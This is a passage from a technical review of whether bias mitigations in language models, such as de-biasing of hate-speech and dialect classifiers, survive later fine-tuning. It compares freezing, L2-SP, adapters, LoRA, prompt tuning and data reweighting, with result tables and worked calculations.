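| Transfer and method | F1 or accuracy | FPRD, own test set | FPRD, templates | Accuracy, news texts | Accuracy, dialect tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab: frozen | 45.42 | 37.71 | 7.82 | 84.45 | – |
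| Stormfront to Gab: L2-SP | 49.31 | 47.03 | 14.24 | 71.88 | – |
| Stormfront to Gab: plain | 49.94 | 42.71 | 12.23 | 75.34 | – |
| Gab to Stormfront: frozen | 47.32 | 25.02 | 8.24 | 64.60 | – |
| Gab to Stormfront: L2-SP | 55.80 | 19.75 | 6.72 | 80.42 | – |
| Gab to Stormfront: plain | 56.43 | 18.03 | 6.86 | 81.18 | – |
| FDCL to DWMW: frozen | 83.25 | – | – | – | 64.80 |
| FDCL to DWMW: L2-SP | 91.38 | – | – | – | 79.95 |
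| FDCL to DWMW: plain | 91.20 | – | – | – | 81.24 |

The first column is F1 for hate speech and accuracy for DWMW. (The published table labels it accuracy throughout, but the hate-speech figures for plain fine-tuning are the F1 scores from the main results.)

In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, freezing reduced bias on all three measures but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. This result compares well even with direct mitigation on Gab, which had a lower F1 of 43.4 but a clearly better FPRD on both tests. The frozen model's higher accuracy on news texts and lower F1 could simply mean that it flags fewer texts, and the paper doesn't report the recall needed to check. The lower FPRD is harder to explain by fewer flags, because FPRD is measured at a threshold that makes the false positive and false negative rates equal.

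The same procedure failed badly in the transfer from Gab to Stormfront. F1 fell by nine points, and accuracy on news texts fell from 81.18% to 64.60%. For 12,500 harmless texts, that means about 4,400 false alarms instead of about 2,350. In the transfer from FDCL to DWMW, the frozen model classified only 64.80% of the dialect tweets correctly, compared with 78.77% for a model that was never de-biased, so a second team that froze the encoder to protect speakers of African American English would have left them worse off.

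L2-SP scored slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on six of the seven bias scores, but most of the differences are small. Jin and colleagues write that L2-SP increased bias in the transfer from Gab to Stormfront, yet its template FPRD there is 6.72, below the 6.86 of plain fine-tuning. All three differences in that transfer are smaller than one standard deviation of the plain fine-tuning results, so they don't show a change in either direction.

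The table gives no standard deviations, so this comparison uses those from the main results. Judged by these, the damage from freezing is more certain than the benefit. The loss of 16 points on dialect tweets is more than ten times the largest standard deviation for any method on that target, and the loss of 17 points on news texts also exceeds the largest standard deviation for Stormfront. The gain on the templates from Stormfront to Gab is 4.4 points, and the standard deviation for plain fine-tuning alone is 3.3.

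### Does limited capacity explain the result?

Jin and colleagues suggest that freezing reduces the encoder's expressive power and so makes the model prone to pick up simple but spurious correlations. The loss of expressive power is plausible, since frozen models classified worse in all three transfers. If the encoder's features distinguish hateful from harmless Stormfront posts poorly, the classification head may do better by giving weight to whether a post mentions a group.

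The second half doesn't follow from the first. The model transferred from Stormfront to Gab also had a frozen encoder and a lower F1, but it was less biased than the plainly fine-tuned one. Limited capacity can make a head rely on whatever features the encoder provides, but whether that increases bias must depend on which features the encoder learned from the upstream data and which of them help predict the target labels.

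Replacing the head seems to have undone some of the bias mitigation, though this rests on a comparison that Jin and colleagues don't make. Their direct mitigation on Gab used nearly the same recipe as the upstream stage of the transfer from Gab to Stormfront, and likewise for Stormfront, so the direct mitigation results show roughly how biased each upstream model was before its head was replaced.

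| Upstream data | FPRD, templates: original head | FPRD, templates: new head, frozen encoder | Accuracy, news texts: original head | Accuracy, news texts: new head, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 3.80 | 7.82 | 83.73 | 84.45 |
| Gab | 4.20 | 8.24 | 81.22 | 64.60 |

In both cases, template FPRD roughly doubled although the encoder's weights had not changed. The figures for news texts are less reliable because the results with the original head varied by 8 to 11 points between runs.

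The method of mitigation may explain the doubling. With a linear head, the importance of a group word is

φ = v · δ,

where v is the head's weights for "hate" minus its weights for "not hate", and δ is the change in the representation when the word is masked. Explanation regularisation makes the product small for the original head, but it doesn't require δ to be small. Suppose δ = (2, −2) and the original head has v = (1, 1). The two parts cancel, and the word has no effect. If a new head learns v = (1, 0.5), the same word adds 1 to the hate score.

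This can't be the whole explanation, since the worst frozen result came from an encoder with adversarial de-biasing, which acts on the representation itself. The closest available figure for that encoder with its original head is 77.1% of dialect tweets classified correctly, from a model trained adversarially on half of FDCL. With a new head trained on DWMW, the frozen encoder reached 64.8%. Adversarial training tends to leave some group information in the representation, and a head fits the DWMW labels better by using it.

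The training settings are another possible cause. Jin and colleagues list step sizes of 0.00001 and 0.000005 for fine-tuning and mention no separate setting for frozen encoders. The optimisers normally used with RoBERTa move each weight by roughly the step size at every step, or about 0.01 in a thousand steps at the larger setting. That is enough when all 125 million weights are trained together, but a new head trained on its own usually needs much larger steps. If they used the same settings throughout, some of the heads on frozen encoders may have been far from fully trained. Their lower F1 would then be weak evidence of what the encoder can represent.

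### The missing control

The experiment also lacks a frozen encoder without mitigation. Jin and colleagues varied whether the upstream stage included mitigation and whether the encoder could change afterwards, but they tested only three of the four combinations.

| Transfer and measure | Plain fine-tuning, no mitigation | Plain fine-tuning, mitigation | Frozen, no mitigation | Frozen, mitigation |
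|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab, FPRD on templates | 14.00 | 12.23 | not tested | 7.82 |
| Gab to Stormfront, accuracy on news texts | 76.98 | 81.18 | not tested | 64.60 |
| FDCL to DWMW, accuracy on dialect tweets | 78.98 | 81.24 | not tested | 64.80 |

The effect of the mitigation on a frozen encoder is the difference between the last two columns. If an unmitigated frozen encoder had scored 50% on news texts, the mitigation would have raised the score by nearly 15 points under freezing, more than three times as much as under plain fine-tuning. If it had scored 65%, the mitigation would have added nothing. The favourable result is just as ambiguous. An unmitigated encoder frozen after training on Stormfront might also have reached a template FPRD of about 8 on Gab, and the improvement would then have come from freezing, not from the first team's work.

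Salman and colleagues did include this kind of control in their work on images, comparing each biased encoder with one from a clean source. Freezing preserved the planted bias better than plain fine-tuning did. If the same holds for mitigations in language models, freezing may well have preserved more of the mitigation in Jin and colleagues' encoders than plain fine-tuning did, but also added more bias of its own.

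That would matter for research, because a better head or a more suitable upstream dataset might then remove the added bias. The cause doesn't affect a second team's choice between the models in the table, though, because the frozen one flags 35% of harmless news texts either way.

### How tightly L2-SP held the weights

Jin and colleagues report L2-SP results for a penalty strength of β = 1. They also tried strengths from 0.000001 to 100 in factors of ten and say that the conclusion didn't change, but they don't give those results.

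A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how wide this range is. A new head starts out guessing, so for two classes the loss is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and the penalty is zero. If training lowers the total at all, the penalty can't end above 0.69, so

‖w − w⁰‖² ≤ 0.69/β.

Spread over about 125 million weights, this limits the typical change in a weight (the root mean square) as follows:

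| β | Largest typical change per weight |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.00007 |
| 100 | 0.000007 |

At the weakest setting, the limit is so loose that L2-SP amounts to plain fine-tuning. At β = 1 the limit is tight, if the code sums the squared changes as the printed formula does, but F1 on Gab was still 49.31, close to plain fine-tuning and well above the frozen encoder's 45.42. Tiny changes spread over many weights were apparently enough to adapt the model and to lose whatever advantage freezing had given. The example of a group feature spread over 100 weights showed the same weakness on a small scale.

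A strong enough penalty must still approach freezing, and from Stormfront to Gab freezing gave very different results from plain fine-tuning. Template FPRD should therefore fall from about 14 towards 8 at some strength, and F1 should fall towards 45. Perhaps β = 100 was too weak for this to happen, or perhaps the scores did change and Jin and colleagues judged the new balance between bias and F1 to be no better. The distinction matters to another team, which might accept losing two points of F1 for half of the reduction in bias. Scores for each strength would show whether L2-SP can offer that trade-off.

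### Why plain fine-tuning kept some of the mitigation

Jin and colleagues also tried to explain why plain fine-tuning didn't simply restore the bias. During fine-tuning, they tracked the importance φ of group words and the length of its gradient ∇φ with respect to the encoder's weights. The gradient indicates how sensitive φ is to small changes in those weights.

One simple step of training changes the encoder's weights by −η∇ℓ, where ℓ is the target loss and η the step size. For a small step, the resulting change in importance is approximately

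Δφ ≈ −η ∇φ · ∇ℓ,

and its size is at most η‖∇φ‖‖∇ℓ‖. If ‖∇φ‖ is a fifth as large, the most that one step can add to the word's importance is also a fifth as large, whatever the target data contain.

Encoders trained with explanation regularisation had smaller values of both φ and its gradient at the start of fine-tuning than encoders without upstream mitigation, and both stayed small throughout. The mitigation had therefore left the encoder with weights that gave group words little influence, and small changes to those weights did not quickly increase that influence. This may also be why L2-SP added little, since a short run of fine-tuning was already unlikely to increase φ much.

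The theoretical argument that accompanies this finding is weaker. When upstream training converges, the gradients of its two objectives must cancel:

∇(classification loss) = −α Σ ∇(φ²) = −2α Σ φ∇φ.

From this, Jin and colleagues suggest that mitigation should transfer best when the upstream model settles at a point where the two objectives agree and both gradients are small. They state the balance in terms of ∇φ, but the relevant term is φ∇φ, which is zero whenever φ is zero, however steep ∇φ is. An upstream model could therefore give a group word no importance and still regain the bias within a few fine-tuning steps. Jin and colleagues observed small gradients in these models, but the penalty doesn't guarantee them in others.

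A first team could measure ‖∇φ‖ before it publishes an encoder and prefer the version with the lower value. Nobody seems to have tested whether this value predicts how much mitigation survives. The measure also would not help a second team that freezes the encoder, because only the head then changes.

### Later studies that point the other way

Two studies from 2022 found little benefit from de-biasing a language model before fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues matched their training length and other settings to those of Jin and colleagues, so longer fine-tuning doesn't explain why their results differ. But Steed and colleagues edited only word embeddings, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder on a related task.

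The results are compatible if mitigation lasts longer when it reaches every layer and when the two tasks are alike. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, vanilla transfer clearly increased bias only between unrelated tasks, from occupations to pronouns. The results also differ less in size than the headline claims suggest, since most of Jin and colleagues' gains over vanilla transfer are modest.

Editing embeddings can sometimes reduce bias. When Jin and colleagues set the embeddings of group words to zero before training on Gab, template FPRD fell from 20.0 to 12.0, about the same as with upstream mitigation, though F1 dropped by nearly six points. Zeroing an embedding removes everything it encoded about the word, whereas the method that Steed and colleagues used removes only a few gender directions. Zeroing the embeddings of words typical of African American English before training on DWMW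 lowered accuracy on dialect tweets from 78.8% to 62.4%.

*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) tested three methods of reducing gender bias in seven language models from the BERT family. All three trained the models further on news text. One swapped gendered words, one increased dropout, and one used an objective that removes gender information from every layer. Each method reduced intrinsic bias. After fine-tuning, extrinsic bias was lower on a test of sentence similarity but higher on occupation prediction and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

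Kaneko and colleagues then measured the bias of two of the models, with and without de-biasing, after every 500 steps of fine-tuning up to 5,500. Bias increased on all three tasks, and the de-biased models were sometimes more biased than the originals even early in fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues attribute the better result on sentence similarity to its smaller training set, which has 5,700 examples compared with 251,000 for occupations and 392,700 for inference. They also found that the imbalance between male and female words was mildest in the similarity data and most severe in the inference data. Because the larger datasets were also more imbalanced, the experiment can't separate the effects of size and imbalance.

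Kaneko and colleagues say these results contradict Jin and colleagues. By their account, Jin and colleagues argued that fine-tuning leaves de-biased models unaffected, and based this on one model and two datasets about gender. The criticism about using a single model is fair, but Jin and colleagues claimed only that part of the de-biasing effect survives fine-tuning, and most of their evidence concerns hate speech and dialect. Kaneko and colleagues also de-biased their models on general text, whereas Jin and colleagues used a related classification task.

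Neither study tested freezing or L2-SP, and no later work seems to have repeated the three-way comparison, either with RoBERTa or a larger model. Researchers have instead looked for ways to protect only part of the network. For example, *PEFTDebias* (2023) freezes a small set of added de-biasing weights while the rest of the model trains. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and uses small added modules for both de-biasing and the target task.

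## Keeping the mitigation in separate or partly frozen weights

A compromise between freezing the whole encoder and using L2-SP is to freeze only the weights that carry the mitigation and train the others. This requires knowing which weights those are, and in Jin and colleagues' encoders, any of the 125 million weights could carry part of the mitigation. Most designs therefore leave the original model unchanged in the upstream stage and train the mitigation into a small added module.

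### Adapters, prompt tuning and LoRA

An adapter is a small network inserted into a layer of the model. It compresses the layer's output h to a few numbers, applies a non-linear function f, expands the result to its original size and adds it back:

new h = h + U f(Dh),

where D and U are the matrices that compress and expand. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, compressed the 768 numbers in each layer of BERT to 16. Their adapters had 304,320 weights in total, less than 0.3% of the model.

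Prompt tuning places a few trainable vectors in front of the input, as if every text began with extra words from outside the vocabulary. Sixteen such vectors for BERT contain only 12,288 numbers.

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + AB.

If W₀ is 768 by 768 and the thin matrices A and B have a width (rank) of 4, they contain 6,144 numbers in total, compared with 589,824 in W₀. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

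### Freezing a de-biasing module and training the rest

Normally a developer trains the module on the target task and freezes the model around it. *PEFTDebias* does the reverse in the second stage:

1. Swap group words in unlabelled text, so that "He is a doctor" also appears as "She is a doctor". This is called counterfactual data augmentation.
2. Freeze BERT, insert a module about 1% of its size, and train only the module to predict hidden words in the augmented text.
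3. Freeze the module, unfreeze BERT, and train BERT and a new head on the labelled target data.

The table compares four kinds of module with plain fine-tuning of the original BERT. In the second row, step 2 trained all of BERT on the augmented text, and plain fine-tuning followed. Sparse fine-tuning changes only a small selection of the model's own weights.

| Method | Occupations: accuracy | Occupations: TPR gap | Gab: F1 | Gab: FPRD, own test set | Gab: FPRD, templates |
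|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning, no mitigation | 81.29 | 13.05 | 68.76 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| all of BERT de-biased, then plain fine-tuning | 81.27 | 12.86 | 62.48 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| frozen adapter | 81.28 | 13.22 | 67.39 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| frozen prompt vectors | 81.10 | 11.98 | 67.15 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| frozen LoRA | 81.28 | 13.67 | 66.91 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| frozen sparse weights | 81.34 | 12.04 | 65.06 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

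Prompt tuning did best. It cut the TPR gap by about one point and nearly halved FPRD on Gab's own test set, but lowered F1 by 1.6 points. The adapter and LoRA also lowered FPRD there, but both left a slightly larger gender gap in occupations than the unmitigated model had. On the templates, the unmitigated model already scored 0.01, so no method could improve much, and LoRA and sparse fine-tuning made the score worse. The table gives no standard deviations, and differences of a point in the TPR gap may be due to chance.

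The de-biasing text in these tests came from the target dataset, so they give little evidence of how well this works for a second team with different data. When the modules were de-biased on Gab and the model was fine-tuned on a larger hate-speech dataset, FPRD was between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 0.34 for plain fine-tuning.

Transfer from occupations to natural language inference gave one better result. On a test of gender bias where the correct answer is always "neutral", the model with frozen prompt vectors was right 21% of the time. This is still low, but the plainly fine-tuned model scored 2%, and models with the other modules scored 1% or 2%.

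### Can a frozen module still do its job?

A module's weights can stay fixed while its effect disappears, because the effect also depends on what the rest of the model feeds into it. Suppose a layer represents a mention of the group as (1, 0), and the adapter has learned to set the first number to zero. The output is (0, 0), so the later layers receive no signal that the text mentions the group. If fine-tuning changes the layer below so that the same mention becomes (0.6, 0.8), the adapter outputs (0, 0.8), and most of the group signal gets through even though the adapter's weights haven't changed.

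With LoRA, freezing the module offers almost no protection, even in principle. The model's output depends only on the sum W = W₀ + AB, so the gradient for W₀ is the same as it would be for W. Apart from weight decay, which would shrink W₀ instead of the sum, training W₀ with AB frozen changes W exactly as plain fine-tuning would if the first team had merged the two into one matrix. LoRA's poor result on occupations is what one would expect from plain fine-tuning of a de-biased model.

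Prompt vectors are less exposed to fine-tuning because they enter below every trained layer, so nothing can alter what goes into them, but the layers that process them still change. *PEFTDebias* instead attributes their success to prompt tuning interfering least with the model's internal computation.

A few runs missing from the published experiments would help to separate these explanations. One could remove the module after fine-tuning and see whether bias rises, or train it along with everything else and see whether freezing it mattered. Testing a module trained on the original text, without the swapped words, would show how much of the benefit comes from the mitigation.

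### Freezing the original model as well

If the second team freezes both the encoder and the de-biasing module and trains only a new module for the target task, the encoder cannot move away from the de-biasing module. *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš, 2021) proposed such a method, ADELE. According to *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package that implements ADELE, the method puts one adapter after the feed-forward part of each layer. Only these adapters learn from the counterfactual text. For a target task, the second team stacks another adapter on top of each one and trains the new adapters.

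*Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* reports that BERT de-biased in this way stays fair even after large-scale training of the task adapters. This is among the more encouraging results for keeping an upstream mitigation. It fits the argument about moving inputs, because far less of the model changes. The protection is still incomplete. The task adapter in the first layer changes the second layer's inputs, so only the lowest de-biasing adapter is certain to get the same inputs as in the upstream stage.

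Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, trained the two kinds of adapter side by side instead of stacking them. In their method, DAM, one adapter learns only the task, and another learns only to defeat an adversary that predicts the group. DAM then freezes both and trains a fusion layer that averages their outputs, with weights that depend on the text. Removing the de-biasing adapter and the fusion layer restores the unmitigated model. They give the example of a search engine that should ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but may need it for "earliest pregnancy symptoms".

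The results below show how well a new probe could recover the group from BERT-base's finished representation. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Occupations: accuracy | Gender recovered | Hate speech: accuracy | Dialect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | 85.07 | 67.15 | 84.83 | 95.87 |
| whole model with adversary | 84.21 | 58.35 | 84.15 | 72.95 |
| task adapter only | 84.84 | 67.80 | 82.25 | 95.89 |
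| one adapter for task and adversary | 84.40 | 60.94 | 83.30 | 77.97 |
| DAM | 84.86 | 58.93 | 84.76 | 73.54 |

DAM removed about as much group information as adversarial training of the whole model and kept accuracy slightly higher, while training fewer than a quarter as many weights. Separate adapters also helped remove two attributes at once. On tweets labelled with the author's gender and one of five age groups, a probe recovered age with 27.4% accuracy after adversarial training of the whole model against both attributes, and with 22.0% accuracy after DAM. Guessing gives 20%. *MAFIA* (2024) likewise trains a separate de-biasing adapter for each type of bias and fuses them, and *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues) stores each mitigation in a sparse subnetwork.

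DAM doesn't solve the second team's problem, though, because the fusion layer needs group labels when it learns the target task. DAM is therefore a form of direct mitigation with replaceable parts. Its results also concern group information in the representation, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that removing this information doesn't guarantee that the classifier treats groups equally well.

### Small modules have biases of their own

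Xie and Lukasiewicz used WinoBias to test whether a second team could reduce bias simply by training fewer weights. They raise the possibility that fine-tuning makes a model forget its de-biasing, but they fine-tuned the original BERT and GPT-2 (an older text-generating model), not their de-biased versions. The bias column shows the F1 gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them, for the harder half of the test.

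| Trained weights | BERT: average F1 | BERT: bias | GPT-2: average F1 | GPT-2: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 69.50 | 2.91 | 63.40 | −0.14 |
| adapters | 66.25 | 0.51 | 60.33 | 0.74 |
| prompt vectors | 54.95 | 3.23 | 52.91 | 1.10 |

BERT was less biased when trained with adapters than with full training, but its F1 was about three points lower. GPT-2 was slightly more biased with adapters. Each figure comes from a single run, so the table can't show that either method is better in general.

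Xie and Lukasiewicz's separate tests of de-biasing show that results also depend on the type of bias. Adapters trained on counterfactual text brought BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, from 57.3 to 51.7, where 50 means no preference. For religion, training on counterfactual text raised the score from 62.9 to 68.0 with adapters and to 83.1 with prompt vectors. They suspect the cause was the word lists, which were shorter for religion and race and contained more ambiguous words. A first team that wants to protect sentences like "I am a Muslim" can't assume that a method that worked for gender will also work for religion.

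The clearest evidence on plain use of these modules comes from Bui and von der Wense's *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (2024). They compared adapters and LoRA with training every weight, using four language models, two toxicity datasets and one dataset of biographies, with five runs for each setting. Average performance fell by less than 1% for almost all models, and each epoch took about 30% less time. The effect on fairness was mixed. On HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts, LoRA worsened the equalised odds gap for religion by 4.9 points in RoBERTa-large but improved it for race by 4.7 points in RoBERTa-base.

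Adapters and LoRA rarely added bias against a group when the fully fine-tuned model had little bias against it. But when that model was heavily biased against a group, they sometimes reduced the bias and sometimes made it much worse, so their effect is hardest to predict for the groups that most need protection.

### Removing group information before LoRA training

*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* tests a LoRA version of the two-stage approach on photographs of faces. In its setup, a developer has the task labels, a compliance officer has the gender labels, and the two may exchange only LoRA modules. The officer trains a module that helps an image model predict gender, then subtracts a multiple of that module from the model's weights to make the model worse at recognising gender. The developer freezes the result and trains a new module for the target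 task.

The alternatives use the gender module during training on the target task. Joint adversarial training alternates between a module that hides gender and one that learns the task. The orthogonality method adds a penalty meant to keep the task module's matrices orthogonal to those of the gender module. The table gives the difference in true positive rates between women and men, in percentage points.

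| Target task | LoRA, no mitigation | Gender removed first | Joint adversarial training | Orthogonality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 40 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| bald | 43.3 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| smiling | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| wearing a hat | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Removing gender as a first step helped only on the hat task. Joint training reduced the gap on every task but also lowered accuracy on each one. For baldness, the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 57.5% to 30.4%. The orthogonality penalty kept accuracy at or slightly above the level without mitigation, but it reduced the gap on only two tasks. The baldness figures deserve some caution because the unmitigated gap varied by 18 points between runs.

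It isn't clear why removing gender first failed. Training on the task may have brought the information back, or the subtraction may never have removed much of it. The study doesn't report how well a probe could still predict gender before the second stage. The explanation of the orthogonality penalty is uncertain too. As printed, its formula is smallest when the product of the two modules' matrices is the identity matrix, which would reward alignment, whereas the product would be zero if the modules were at right angles.

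### Adding the mitigation after fine-tuning

If the de-biasing weights are in a separate module, the second team can fine-tune the original model first and add them afterwards, so fine-tuning cannot overwrite them. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* comes closest to testing this. Its method, BiasUnlearn, trains a LoRA module to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely. Another term in the training loss penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

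The researchers trained modules on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then loaded them into the instruction-tuned versions without further training. On StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, the instruction-tuned Mistral's score fell from 65.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 66.0% to 50.8%. Modules trained directly on the instruction-tuned models lowered the scores to 49.2% and 48.4%, so the transferred modules achieved most of the same reduction. General language ability hardly changed.

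From this, the paper concludes that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be "essentially unbiased". But the experiment shows only that the original stereotypes survived instruction tuning in a form that the same correction still fits, much as Yahia and colleagues found. No model in it was de-biased and then fine-tuned, and the two-weight model showed that training that leaves a stereotype in place can also bring it back after it has been removed.

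The result suggests a practical but untested alternative for the second team in the hate-speech case. A new classification head would have been trained on representations produced without the module, and adding the module would change them, so the team would have to check accuracy as well as bias and might need to retrain the head. The result is also limited because StereoSet measures intrinsic bias and supplied both the training and the test sentences.

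### Choosing how much each weight may change

When the mitigation has no module of its own, a team can estimate which of the model's existing weights matter most for bias. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, did this for medical images. They calculated two Fisher importances for every weight, one for its effect on a measure of bias (B) and one for its effect on correct diagnosis (P). After rescaling both within each layer, they set

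M = |tanh(B/P)|

and multiplied the weight's training signal by M. If B is 0.2 and P is 0.8, M is 0.24 and the weight changes slowly. With the values reversed, M is almost 1. After updating the encoder in this way, they reset the head's most bias-related weights to zero and trained the head with the encoder frozen.

The table compares this with fine-tuning only the last layer and with fine-tuning every weight using balanced data and a fairness term. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and guessing scores 0.5. The skin images test for bias by skin tone and the X-rays test for bias by age. Both come from datasets not used in training.

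| Weights updated | Skin: AUC | Skin: equalised odds gap | X-ray: AUC | X-ray: equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.871 | 0.051 |
| last layer | 0.571 | 0.113 | 0.867 | 0.056 |
| all | 0.587 | 0.123 | 0.869 | 0.044 |
| masked (SWiFT) | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.873 | 0.025 |

Last-layer training reduced bias more than full training on the skin images but increased it on the X-rays, perhaps because a new head can't correct every fault in a fixed encoder. The masked updates did best on both datasets. The mask itself also mattered, since replacing it with random values gave an AUC of 0.615 and a gap of 0.128 on the skin images.

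Yan and colleagues were removing bias from finished models and had group labels available. To keep an existing mitigation, a team would want the opposite mask, which *SWiFT* doesn't test. It would slow the weights most important for bias and let the others learn. The team that built the mitigated encoder could calculate the mask and publish it with the encoder, so the team fine-tuning it would need no group labels. The mask would resemble Fisher-weighted L2-SP, but it would limit how fast each weight changes instead of pulling it back toward its starting value, so a long enough training run could still undo the mitigation.

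### Training the head first

A simpler measure is to protect the encoder only at the start, while the new head is still random. With a linear head v and logistic loss, the training signal that reaches a text's representation is

(p − y)v,

where p is the predicted probability and y the correct label. A new head predicts about 50% for everything, so p − y is about one half in size for every text, even for texts that the encoder already represents well. Because v is random, the signal also pushes the representation in an arbitrary direction. The encoder's weights begin to change before the head has learned anything about the task.

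*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proposes first training the head alone on a frozen encoder, then training both together. By the second step, most errors are smaller and the head's weights reflect features that help with the task. On ten test sets of images unlike the training data, the two-step method averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for training only the head and 59.3% for plain fine-tuning. It did at least as well as both alternatives on every test set and took about the same computation as plain fine-tuning.

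These results concern accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that training the head first reduced forgetting, but they didn't measure bias either. Neither Jin and colleagues nor the de-biasing studies above tested this order, so whether it helps preserve a bias mitigation appears to be an open question.

The benefit is likely to be only partial. In the earlier example of 360 posts, suppose the encoder passes on whether a post is hostile or mild but not whether it mentions the group. A head trained on these features would learn the average rates of hateful labels, 84% for hostile posts and 27% for mild ones. For the posts that mention the group, its probabilities would add up to 100, but 110 of those posts are labelled hateful. Training the head would therefore halve the shortfall, from 20 to 10. Once the encoder is free to change, fine-tuning would still tend to bring the group information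 back, because doing so reduces the remaining shortfall.

Training the head first could also leave a team starting full fine-tuning from a classifier like Jin and colleagues' frozen dialect model, which flagged many harmless tweets in African American English. The encoder would then adapt to a head that had already learned to rely on dialect.

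## Choosing a procedure and checking the result

Bias comes back during fine-tuning mainly because using group information lowers the loss on the target data. A team with a de-biased encoder should therefore look at the target dataset first. If the team can change the data so that group information no longer lowers the loss, it may not need to protect the encoder.

### Repairing the target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how far the target data can override bias in the starting model. They trained one image network to tell women from men in CelebA photographs, so that its features would carry a lot of gender information. As controls, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every weight of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 photographs at a time, and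 compared the false positive rates for women and men.

The network trained on gender was more biased than the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased than the controls for the other seven. The starting model mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, and when it was harder to see than gender.

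More data usually reduced the influence of the starting model. The gap between the gender network and a control closed at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The earrings figure is slightly at odds with the difference at 1,024, but that difference was the smallest of the four, and the two tests chose their controls differently. On a set of everyday scenes selected so that the objects strongly predicted gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the gap. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that training on data this skewed keeps reinforcing the network's use of gender.

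Women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the target data, and the fine-tuned network wrongly detected bags on men far more often than on women. The researchers then raised that share in the training data, either by using different photographs or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones, and left the test data at 20%. The table shows the results.

| Women's share of positive examples | New photographs: AUC | New photographs: gap in false positive rates | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: gap |
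|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Moving from 20% to 30% with new photographs cut the gap by about 40% without measurably reducing accuracy. Reweighting reduced the gap less but needs no new data. With only 128 photographs, reducing the gap required larger shifts.

A similar change helped networks trained on too few examples of some kinds of object. One network, pretrained on ImageNet, was then trained on 128 pictures to recognise household objects from richer and poorer homes around the world. When the share of pictures from the more diverse source rose from 10% to 20%, its accuracy on that source rose from 8.4% to 21.7%. With the share at 10%, a network pretrained on a geographically diverse collection reached 13.1%.

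These experiments used one kind of image network and started from biased models, not de-biased ones. But if a network with strong gender bias and an ordinary one end up equally biased after fine-tuning on enough target data, a de-biased network probably will too. Upstream mitigation should therefore matter most to teams with small datasets.

For hate speech, the 360 posts in the two-weight example show how reweighting could work. Among the posts that mention the group, 80 of the 90 hostile ones and 30 of the 90 mild ones carry the hateful label. Suppose the team counts each harmless post in this set twice. The hateful share becomes 80/100 (80%) for the hostile posts and 30/150 (20%) for the mild ones, the same rates as for the other posts. The model's errors on the posts that mention the group now sum to zero, so the group weight stays at zero.

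Reweighting needs only a list of group words, but a real team wouldn't know which posts are hostile in wording. It could only equalise the overall rates of hateful posts, which are 110 out of 180 among posts that mention the group and 90 out of 180 among the rest. To do that, it would give the harmless posts that mention the group a weight of 1.57 instead of 2. The group weight would then rise to 0.24, about a third of the 0.69 it would reach with no reweighting.

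Balancing the data can also fail outright, as it did when Steed and colleagues tried it on occupations. Salman and colleagues found that balanced data removed a planted bias only when the encoder could change, so a team that balances its data has a reason not to freeze the encoder.

### Direct mitigation

A team with group labels or a suitable word list should also try direct mitigation. In Jin and colleagues' hate-speech experiments, this left much less bias on the templates than any transferred mitigation, though it lowered F1.

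The de-biased encoder can still serve as the starting point. Jin and colleagues tested this against a control encoder trained on the same upstream data without mitigation. All the models below had direct mitigation on the target task.

| Target and starting encoder | F1 | FPRD, own test set | FPRD, templates | Accuracy, news texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab: RoBERTa | 43.4 | 29.3 | 4.2 | 81.2 |
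| Gab: trained on Stormfront, no mitigation | 45.3 | 29.9 | 5.0 | 86.2 |
| Gab: trained on Stormfront, de-biased | 44.9 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 89.3 |
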